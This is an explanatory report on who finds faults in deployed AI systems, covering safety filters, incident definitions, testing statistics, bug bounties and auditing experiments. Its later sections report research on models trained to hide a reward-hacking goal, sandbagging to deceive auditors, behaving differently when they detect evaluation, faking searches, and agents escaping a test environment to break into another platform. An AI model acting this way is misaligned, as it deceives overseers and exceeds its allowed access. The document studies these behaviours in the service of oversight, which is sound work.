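# Who detects faults in deployed AI systems: outside testing, incident reporting and the maintenance records of safety filters

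## Deployed AI systems and the people placed to notice a fault

A deployed AI system is one that people already use for real tasks, such as a public chatbot or a tool inside a bank, school or hospital. The organisation that builds the system normally tests it before release, which catches many faults but not all of them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs on different occasions, so a system that passes a test once may fail it later. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently after release.

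Some faults therefore appear only in use. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it, an outside tester or the person affected might notice them. Who hears about the fault after that, and how soon? Many systems also have safety filters, which are meant to block harmful requests and answers. These filters need upkeep, and their maintenance records may not prove that they still work.

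### The path of one request

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's drug information chatbot what dose to give a patient. The company that built the underlying AI model and can change it is the *developer*. The hospital, which uses someone else's AI for its own purposes, is the *deployer*.

The question goes first to the application, the program behind the chat window, which usually adds standing instructions, earlier parts of the conversation and perhaps a page from a search of the hospital's own drug guide before passing it to the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's guide *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) treats the model as the engine and the system as the whole product around it, including document search, filters and tools. A model with excellent scores on standard tests may still fail once a deployer adds its own data and software.

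An input filter comes next. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on its Azure cloud service check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. If a prompt reaches the severity level that the settings block, the application receives an error message instead of an answer.

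A prompt that passes goes on to a model, which may not be the one the user expects. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks either a fast model or a slower, more deliberate one for each question, with smaller versions taking over when a user has reached a usage limit. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model, and a less capable Claude model may answer the requests that the checks flag.

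The answer then goes through an output filter. In *PLLuM* (2025), a project that built a family of Polish language models, a component called Guard checks both the model's input and its output. If an answer breaks a rule, Guard can have the model repair it and then check the new version before delivering it. Other filters act while the model is still writing. OpenAI serves some GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that monitor the model itself and can stop an unsafe answer partway. On Azure, an application that displays text as it arrives may already have shown the user the start of an answer when the filter cuts off the rest.

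Finally, the deployer and whoever runs the model may each have some record of the exchange in their logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers run slower, more thorough classifiers over exchanges that the live filter flagged, and periodically review pooled logs for failures that a check on one conversation would miss.

A *safety filter* is a separate component, usually a classifier, that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those it judges harmful. It supplements whatever the model learned in training about declining requests. Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth" and acknowledges that no single layer is perfect.

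### Where a fault can get in

The most obvious source of a fault is the model, which may state a dose ten times too high as fluently as a correct one. The application can cause the same error by giving a sound model an outdated page from the drug guide, and the two faults look identical to the nurse.

A filter can fail by letting harmful text through or by blocking harmless text. It can also work as designed and still not help. Azure's four main classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so they aren't designed to catch an answer that gives the wrong dose. The closest check Microsoft lists is for "groundedness", which flags answers that the source documents do not support. It only helps where it is available and someone has supplied the documents.

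Faults can also occur in the serving infrastructure, the servers and software that carry requests back and forth. When Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The application receives the usual success code, with an error note in one field of the response. Microsoft advises developers to check for that note. If they don't, neither the hospital nor the nurse has any sign that the filter was off.

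Updates are harder to spot, because a developer can change a model, a router or a filter while the chat window stays the same. OpenAI trains its GPT-5 router continuously, partly on signals such as users switching models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who present a system for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, note that users of hosted software often cannot tell which version they have, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce after a fix. Some hidden changes are deliberate. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a covert limit on its use for AI research, and withdrew the policy within about a day after researchers and developers objected. A user who got a worse answer because of the limit had no direct way to tell it from a malfunction.

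A system can have a fault even when nothing in it has changed or broken. For example, staff on a children's ward may ask about infant doses using a chatbot that its makers tested on adult doses. Longpre and colleagues think developers and deployers are especially likely to miss serious flaws when a system is used in a setting that nobody considered during development.

### Who can see what

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to customers, and that neither is the person asking the questions. Two other parties matter for finding faults. An *independent tester* is someone the developer does not employ or direct, such as a university group or a public body. An *affected bystander* does not use the system but is affected by its results, such as a patient on a hospital ward that uses it.

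| Party | On the ward | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the model | The model's internals, versions and test results; live requests too, if it runs the service and its privacy terms allow | The model and its own filters |
| Deployer | The hospital | Its own application's settings and logs, staff complaints, local practice | Instructions, source documents, some filter settings, and whether to keep the tool |
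| Independent tester | A university group | Answers to its own test questions; more if someone grants access | Nothing in the system, but it can report or publish |
| User | The nurse | Her own conversation and what follows from it | How far she relies on the answer |
| Affected bystander | The patient | The effect on himself, perhaps without knowing that an AI played a part | Nothing in the system, but he can complain |

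In practice, the roles are less neatly separated than the rows suggest. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, add the model host, the company whose computers run the model, and show how roles combine and split. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and offers the application. Mistral developed Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts for other firms to build on, so both Microsoft and those firms receive requests. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can run it on their own machines, where no central party collects usage data.

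A host that has usage data may also not be free to read it. Stein and colleagues note that users and application builders often expect privacy from the host, although a host may still process usage data anonymously for safety purposes. Microsoft keeps no prompts or answers for the purposes of content filtering, so anyone who later wants to know what the filter missed needs another record.

A tester paid by the developer under contract is more independent than the developer's own staff but less independent than an outsider. An outsider may have only the access that any customer has, which is the right access for some purposes. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators reach a system the way its users do, with the same filters and tools in place, because otherwise they are testing something that nobody uses. But a tester working this way doesn't learn what other people ask the system.

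A nurse sees very little of how an AI system works but can tell that the figure on the screen is wrong for a particular patient, which the developer's logs probably don't show. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that signs of harm are scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and applications, and that no single party can see them all.

### A wrong dose that a nurse catches

Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse to give ten times the correct dose of a drug. She knows the drug and doubts the figure, so she checks the printed guide and gives the right amount.

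The chatbot has a *fault*. Longpre and colleagues use the word "flaw" to mean a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some policy, stated or unstated, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Whatever makes the chatbot multiply the dose fits that description. It was there before the nurse asked her question, and it remains after she caught the error because nobody has repaired it.

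The same condition is a *hazard*, which Longpre and colleagues define as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers favour that word, while security specialists tend to say "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define an *incident* as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Nobody was hurt on the ward, so the event was an incident only if it broke a policy, such as a hospital rule forbidding the chatbot to state any dose that is not in the guide. Under such a rule, it became an incident as soon as the figure appeared on the screen.

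Their table has no entry for *near miss*, the term most people would use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, defines a near miss as an unwanted and unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions. In the nurse's case, one such condition would have been a less experienced nurse.

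Other bodies would classify the caught dose differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, limits "incident" to actual harm and puts near misses under hazards, so the dose would be a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, would count it as an incident because its definition includes "near harm" (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). The dose would fall outside the EU AI Act's narrower category of "serious incident", which requires harm that has already occurred.

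Medicine has argued over these terms for much longer and has not settled them either. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions*, a near miss never reaches the patient, as when a nurse discovers a dispensing error before giving the drug. If she hands over the wrong medicine and the patient refuses it, the institute calls it an incident. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US health agency AHRQ, describes almost the same case, in which pills go to the wrong man in a shared room, but calls it a near miss because he recognised the mistake and came to no harm.

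The US medication-error council NCC MERP (2022) avoids the dispute by using nine categories. The chatbot's tendency to inflate doses fits category A, circumstances with the capacity to cause error. The caught dose fits B, an error that did not reach the patient. If the patient had received it without harm, the event would fall under C, or under D if staff had to monitor him to confirm he was unharmed. Categories E to H cover increasingly serious harm, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

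For AI systems, it makes sense to call the caught dose a near miss and to note separately whether it broke a rule. Anyone comparing two counts of "AI incidents" should first check whether both include near misses.

### Recall, false alarms and delay

Two figures describe how well a filter sorts what passes through it. *Recall* is the share of truly harmful cases that it catches:

recall = harmful cases caught ÷ all harmful cases

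The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags:

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Both also apply to monitors and tests. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 of those, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 1%. Even at that low rate, only about 8% of the flagged requests are harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common. A stricter setting would catch more of the 100 harmful requests the filter missed, but it would also annoy more innocent users. Which error matters more depends on the use.

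The two figures also differ in how easy they are to measure. People tend to complain when a filter wrongly blocks them. The 100 harmful requests that got through look like ordinary traffic, so somebody has to find them another way to calculate recall. A recall figure from launch may no longer be accurate a year later.

There are also two delays to measure. *Detection delay* is the time from a fault's first effect until someone able to act recognises the fault. *Notification delay* is the time from that recognition until someone tells those affected or the authorities.

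Suppose the chatbot first inflates a dose on 3 June. On 10 June a nurse catches an inflated dose, assumes it is a one-off and mentions it to a colleague. On 17 June the pharmacist who manages the tool hears of a second case and sees the pattern, and on 20 June the hospital warns its other wards and the developer. Detection took 14 days and notification took three. If the nurse counts as someone able to act, detection took seven days and notification took ten, which makes the hospital look faster at detecting faults but slower to report them. The pharmacist's date is the better one to use, because the nurse could protect her own patient but could not stop the chatbot from giving the same figure to another ward.

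## Reasons to expect outsiders or developers to find more faults

A nurse and a pharmacist found the dosing fault on the hospital ward and told the company that built the model. The developer could easily have been the first to find a different fault. If a chatbot invents a source in one answer out of every thousand, no single ward is likely to see a pattern, but a developer searching its logs might. There are good arguments for expecting either group, developers or outsiders (everyone the developer does not employ), to find more faults.

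### The case for outsiders

Outsiders know things that a developer's staff do not. A pharmacist testing a chatbot, for example, will ask about drug combinations that a programmer has never heard of. Longpre and colleagues expect outside reports to bring a wider range of subject knowledge and new ways of looking for flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) explains a similar theory about software testing, that each tester has slightly different skills and habits and so tries inputs that nobody else would.

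A large developer can also hire specialists such as pharmacists, and outsiders do not think differently just because they work elsewhere. If outsiders all run the same public test sets, they will mostly find the same faults. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real questions. Kaur concludes that the two sets cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of attacks.

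Outsiders also have no stake in the release date. An employee who finds a serious fault the week before a launch may feel some pressure to call it minor. Kaur thinks better methods cannot remove this conflict of interest, which is why independent evaluation matters. But outsiders have their own interests. Maillart and colleagues note that finding a rare or critical flaw can make a security researcher's career, which is a reason to hunt for spectacular faults and ignore dull ones. Developers also have a reason to find faults, since they face complaints and perhaps lawsuits if they release a faulty system.

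Another argument is that outsiders use the system under real conditions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation that a company used to test customer-service agents before release. The simulation used mock versions of any tools that could change a customer's records, so the tests could not show how the real back-end systems would behave or what lasting side effects an agent might have. For example, an agent that refunded the same order twice might well pass the tests.

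Tests also tend to be easy to distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of the real ones. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file named "solution.py" often revealed a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

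This argument holds for users and deployers but is weaker for independent testers. A university group also has to make up its test questions, whereas a developer can replay real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. The replays were much closer to real use than conventional tests were on the study's three measures of whether a model can spot or suspects a test.

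Finally, outsiders far outnumber developers. The programmer Eric Raymond's slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" expresses the hope that a large enough crowd will find everything. Maillart and colleagues examined this idea using 35 bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders who report flaws. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, but programmes with twice as many researchers tended to turn up more than twice as many flaws.

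Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries fell off roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since a programme's launch, as researchers moved on to newer programmes. At that rate, researchers find about 40% as many faults in the tenth week as in the first, and about a fifth as many in a week one year after launch. This decline is a problem for AI systems because an update may introduce faults long after launch.

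### The case for developers

A developer has access to the model's weights, its training data and often its logs. If the model gives a wrong dose, the developer can check whether the error was already in the training data, or run the exact version that produced it. Williams and colleagues measured how much the logs help to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Forecasts that replayed recent private conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75. When they used WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average factor rose to 2.44. They also tested whether forecasts improve with access to the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders normally cannot see. For the kinds of misbehaviour where this might matter, the error was 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

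The logs help, but an outsider with old public data did not do too badly. The logs also have gaps. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and requests through the programming interface, which is how a hospital would normally connect its own chatbot. The forecasts were also sometimes badly wrong. In GPT-5.4, one form of misbehaviour, using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as the replays had suggested. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay setup and the live system, which they think better engineering could reduce.

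Developers also know what changed in the last update and where earlier versions went wrong, and they can start looking for faults before anyone else has the product. Security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, give some idea of how much this head start matters. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) found in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that about 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in general use, compared with half of the in-house reports.

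Familiarity leads people to look for the faults they already know about. OpenAI was not tracking the calculator trick when it appeared in GPT-5.1, although Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. That result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about when they went back to it.

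The developer's last advantage is that it can change the system, which helps it find faults as well as fix them. It can change one component at a time and see whether the fault goes away. A university group that gets a wrong dose from the hospital's chatbot can't easily tell whether the error came from the model or the drug guide. But someone has to notice the wrong dose before anyone can start changing components, and the developer may decide not to fix the fault. Once it has published a model's weights, it also can't repair the copies that other people run.

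### Why rare faults escape testing before release

Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, and a developer runs 10,000 test conversations that closely resemble real use. The chance that the fault never appears is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

so there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. If the released system then has 10 million conversations a day, the same fault will appear about 100 times a day. The testers need not have done anything wrong. Kaur's figures show that even 100,000 tests would miss this fault 37% of the time, and that it takes about 300,000 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Replaying real conversations does not get round the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

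Tests that find no failures put an upper bound on the failure rate but don't show that it is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. A system that handles 10 million conversations a day could stay within that bound and still fail 3,000 times a day.

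The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but they often are not. Test writers tend to produce many variations on one template, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. The rule also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. If they don't, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in real use.

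Testing before release works well for common faults. Kaur calculates that a fault that appears once in 100 conversations has less than a 5% chance of going unseen in 299 tests. Skilled testers can also search for rare faults deliberately. In one of Kaur's illustrations, which uses invented figures, an expert campaign would break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide when testing for a fault that appears once in 1,000. The example shows why a few good testers may be more useful than a very long list of questions.

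Testers can sometimes forecast rare failures from a small test. The same prompt may get a safe answer most of the time and a harmful one occasionally, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p of a harmful answer to each test prompt. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so they extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities, assuming that −log(−log p) for the worst prompt rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to give a useful warning, but not to certify that a system is safe. The method favours developers, who can often read p directly from the model, while an outsider may have to send the same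 prompt hundreds of times to estimate it.

A fault that appears 100 times a day can still go unnoticed. Suppose one user in 20 recognises the wrong answer, and one in ten of those users reports it. The developer then receives one report every two days, probably from a different hospital each time and mixed in with unrelated complaints. The developer's logs may contain all 100 cases, but someone has to find them among 10 million conversations. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless conversations.

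### Estimating how many faults nobody has found

When two groups search separately for faults, the number they both find helps estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists use this idea, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose developers find 40 flaws in a chatbot and outsiders find 30, of which 12 are on both lists. Outsiders found 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the flaws, and that came to 30 flaws, then the total must be 100:

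total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. A smaller overlap would raise the estimate.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applies the same formula to two lists of deaths, gives four:

- The two sources are independent, so being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other.
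- Someone can correctly match the entries that appear on both lists.
- Every case has the same chance of being found.
- The population does not change during the count.

Deaths meet the last condition, but AI flaws may not, because an update can remove some and add others while testing is under way. It can also be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. One tester might report that a chatbot gets infant doses wrong, and another that it misplaces decimal points. If these are the same flaw and nobody realises it, the overlap will be undercounted and the estimate will be too high.

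Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the chatbot has another 50 flaws that appear only when people write in Welsh, and neither group tests it in Welsh. The counts are still 40, 30 and 12, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150 and 92 flaws remain unfound.

The estimate can be too low even if neither group is completely blind to anything. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard, and the groups search independently. Developers find 70% of the easy flaws and outsiders find 50%, while each finds only 10% of the hard ones. On average, the results would be:

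| | Flaws that exist | Developers find | Outsiders find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 35 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 18 |

The formula now gives 40 × 30 ÷ 18, or about 67 flaws, which would leave only 15 unfound, but 48 actually remain. Both groups found many of the same easy flaws, which makes their search look more thorough than it was.

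Public health researchers have a similar problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French studies, warns that the doctors who record a diagnosis in hospital data are often the ones who notify the disease registers too. Cases then tend to appear in both sources or in neither, which makes the estimate of total cases too low. Checking for this requires at least one more source, which for a chatbot might be user complaints.

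Software engineers have tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used specifications that professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and none of the models was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five inspectors, the best models had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Comparing developers with outsiders as two groups is like having only two inspectors, so it's safer to read the 42 unfound flaws as a rough minimum than as a forecast.

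### What happened when software companies paid outsiders

Software companies have paid outsiders to find security flaws for decades. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known early study of this practice, covered about three years of the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Chrome spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, and Firefox spent about $570,000 on 190. The programmes accounted for 28% of the patched flaws listed in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those listed in Firefox's.

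Finifter and colleagues, quoted in the trade magazine Network Computing, put the average cost of rewards for reporting flaws at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, against about $500 a day for one developer on a browser's security team. That seems a good price for a quarter of the patched flaws, though a company also needs staff to read and confirm the reports. Most people who received a reward received only one, so a company can't count on any particular outsider to keep looking.

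Atefi and colleagues had much more data, up to September 2022. For Chromium, they counted 12,221 valid reports from outsiders and 13,137 from Google's own staff and tools. For Firefox, they counted 1,837 from outsiders and 4,229 from inside. Insiders reported more in both cases, though only slightly more for Chromium. We can't tell from these totals which side is better at finding flaws, because nobody knows how many hours each spent looking.

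Outsiders' reports also differed significantly from in-house ones in the type of weakness, the part of the browser affected and the severity. In Chromium, for example, the most common in-house find was an error involving the limits of a memory buffer, while outsiders most often reported code that used a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. These differences are better evidence for having outside testers than the raw totals are, because they suggest that a company would not find all the same flaws just by hiring more staff.

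Only 4% to 12% of flaws had a second, independent finder, depending on the browser and the type of release. In a capture-recapture analysis, such a small overlap would mean that many flaws remained, but the overlap also stays small because companies often patch a flaw before anyone else has time to find it. Rediscoveries tended to come soon after the first report. Atefi and colleagues think that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

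Outsiders did not always find the flaws that mattered most. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had used, and 71% of these were high severity, compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. The number of attacks is small, so the exact figures may not mean much.

It is less clear whether publishing flaws gets them repaired faster. Maillart and colleagues credit "full disclosure", publishing a flaw so that everyone can see it, with forcing software owners to admit to flaws and fix them, but they mention this as background and do not measure it. The practice later developed into "responsible disclosure", in which the finder gives the owner time to prepare a patch before publishing. Atefi and colleagues report average repair times of 81 days for flaws in Chromium versions in general use and 74 days for Firefox. But they did not compare flaws that someone had threatened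 to publish with other flaws, so these averages don't show whether publication speeds up repairs.

Two differences between AI systems and browsers weaken the comparison. Outsiders can read the source code of Chromium and Firefox, just as staff can, but with most commercial chatbots they see only the answers. A browser flaw also usually works the same way each time, whereas Jones and colleagues show that a prompt may produce a harmful answer only occasionally. A developer who tries the prompt once or twice may therefore conclude that the report is wrong.

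In the browser programmes, one company received the report, paid for it and repaired the flaw. An AI flaw, however, may affect several companies at once, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. This is one reason Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want shared channels for passing on reports. They also want legal protection for the researchers who make them.

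People also disagree more about what counts as a flaw in an AI system than in ordinary software. Almost everyone considers a memory error in a browser a flaw, but a chatbot's answer may be acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another. Google's reward programme for AI covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines, according to Longpre and colleagues, and complaints about content go elsewhere. The nurse's wrong dose did not involve an attack, so a programme that pays only for security flaws would give nobody a financial reason to look for it.

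## Experiments in which several teams test the same AI system

The organisers of an experiment, unlike those of the browser programmes, can give every team the same system and decide how much access and time each team gets. If they also plant the faults themselves, they know how many there are and can calculate recall instead of estimating it by capture-recapture.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic researchers ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task well, and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports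 that three of the four teams found the goal. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, whereas a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

This suggests that access matters, but only one team had the restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The organisers couldn't check by swapping the teams, because people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. AI agents can repeat it, because each run starts with no memory of the earlier ones. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success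 rate to 42%.

Four independent attempts would be enough to reach 43% if somebody could always recognise the right answer, since 1 − 0.87^4 ≈ 0.43. The pool was presumably larger, so the agents probably made some of the same mistakes or lost right answers among wrong ones. The tools that were key to winning either searched the training data or looked for meaningful patterns in the model's internal activity. Outsiders rarely have either kind of tool for a commercial model.

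The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic made a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two were *sandbagging*, which means hiding their abilities by doing badly on tests. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to arouse suspicion. A "blue team" of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging.

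In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models, read their test answers and examine their internal activity, but it could not train them. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It rated each harmless model as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and it recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for release.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the sandbagger the team had missed, which allowed the team to identify it. The team also correctly cleared one harmless model. But it lost confidence in the one sandbagger it had correctly identified earlier, so it ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would average two and a half.

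Because the same people examined the same models in both phases, differences in skill can't explain much of the change. But the second phase added time as well as access, and the team still ran short of time. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that, with time to train the remaining models in the same way, the team would probably have caught the other sandbagger and cleared a second harmless model.

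Auditing games can show only how outsiders perform under different conditions, not how they compare with developers, because the developers already know what is wrong with the model.

### What more access adds

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered the user, some invented citations about AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model until it had written a fixed amount of text, then made ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

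With an ordinary chat connection, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it give the model raw text to continue, instead of chat messages, made almost no difference, and the investigator never used this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model wrote a varied set of texts for the investigator and ran them all, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Both versions of the tool gave the same access to the model, so the improvement came from using that access more skilfully.

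Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier types of model but lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against confessing. One such tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the model often admitted to faults it did not have.

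Goyal and colleagues separated access from two other resources, the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power available to analyse the answers. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources in three tasks. One task was to estimate a model's *fairness gap*, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

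Another task was to detect when a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. The last was to detect lies by four large language models. For these two detection tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of more computing power |
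|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor has enough computing power | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting replaced answers | Average score rises by about 0.19, from 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | Average score rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, then barely at all | Score rises by about 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Score rises by 0.035 at most, given plenty of examples |

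An outsider who can ask enough questions can measure a fairness gap almost as well as someone with full access, because the answers contain the necessary information. If the auditor sees only a yes or a no, however, asking more questions does not help to detect replaced answers. Lie detection scored 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer of the model's internal activity, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 examples alone. With 3,000 examples and that layer, it scored 0.98.

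Outside investigators may get much less than this in practice. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

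Access to the inside of a model may matter less when the model is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planting one flaw in each of 24 and leaving eight clean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, with access only to the model's predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two clean models, but this barely improved its description of how those models behaved.

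The three runs on each model always gave the same result for the planted flaw, so repeating the audit found nothing more. In the hidden-goal game, by contrast, pooling many attempts more than tripled the success rate. Adding testers helps only if they don't all succeed and fail on the same cases.

GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. People who knew which three kinds of flaw to expect wrote a short program that found all 24 flaws. Developers have a similar advantage when they look for kinds of fault they already know.

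### Planted faults and natural ones

All these success rates depend on how the researchers made the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same 14 behaviours into their models by different methods. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. It's unclear which type most resembles a model whose fault arose by accident.

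Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to do one narrow thing changes a small, recognisable part of it, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were large, and they told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to report, though not that anyone had planted them. It missed only one, the smallest of the planted reversals, in which a symptom that should raise a patient's predicted risk lowered it instead.

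Some planted faults are probably harder to find than accidental ones, which nobody designs to escape notice. Taylor and colleagues' red team, for example, worked hard to mislead the blue team, as a dishonest developer might. But sandbagging that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to remove by further training than sandbagging that develops by itself.

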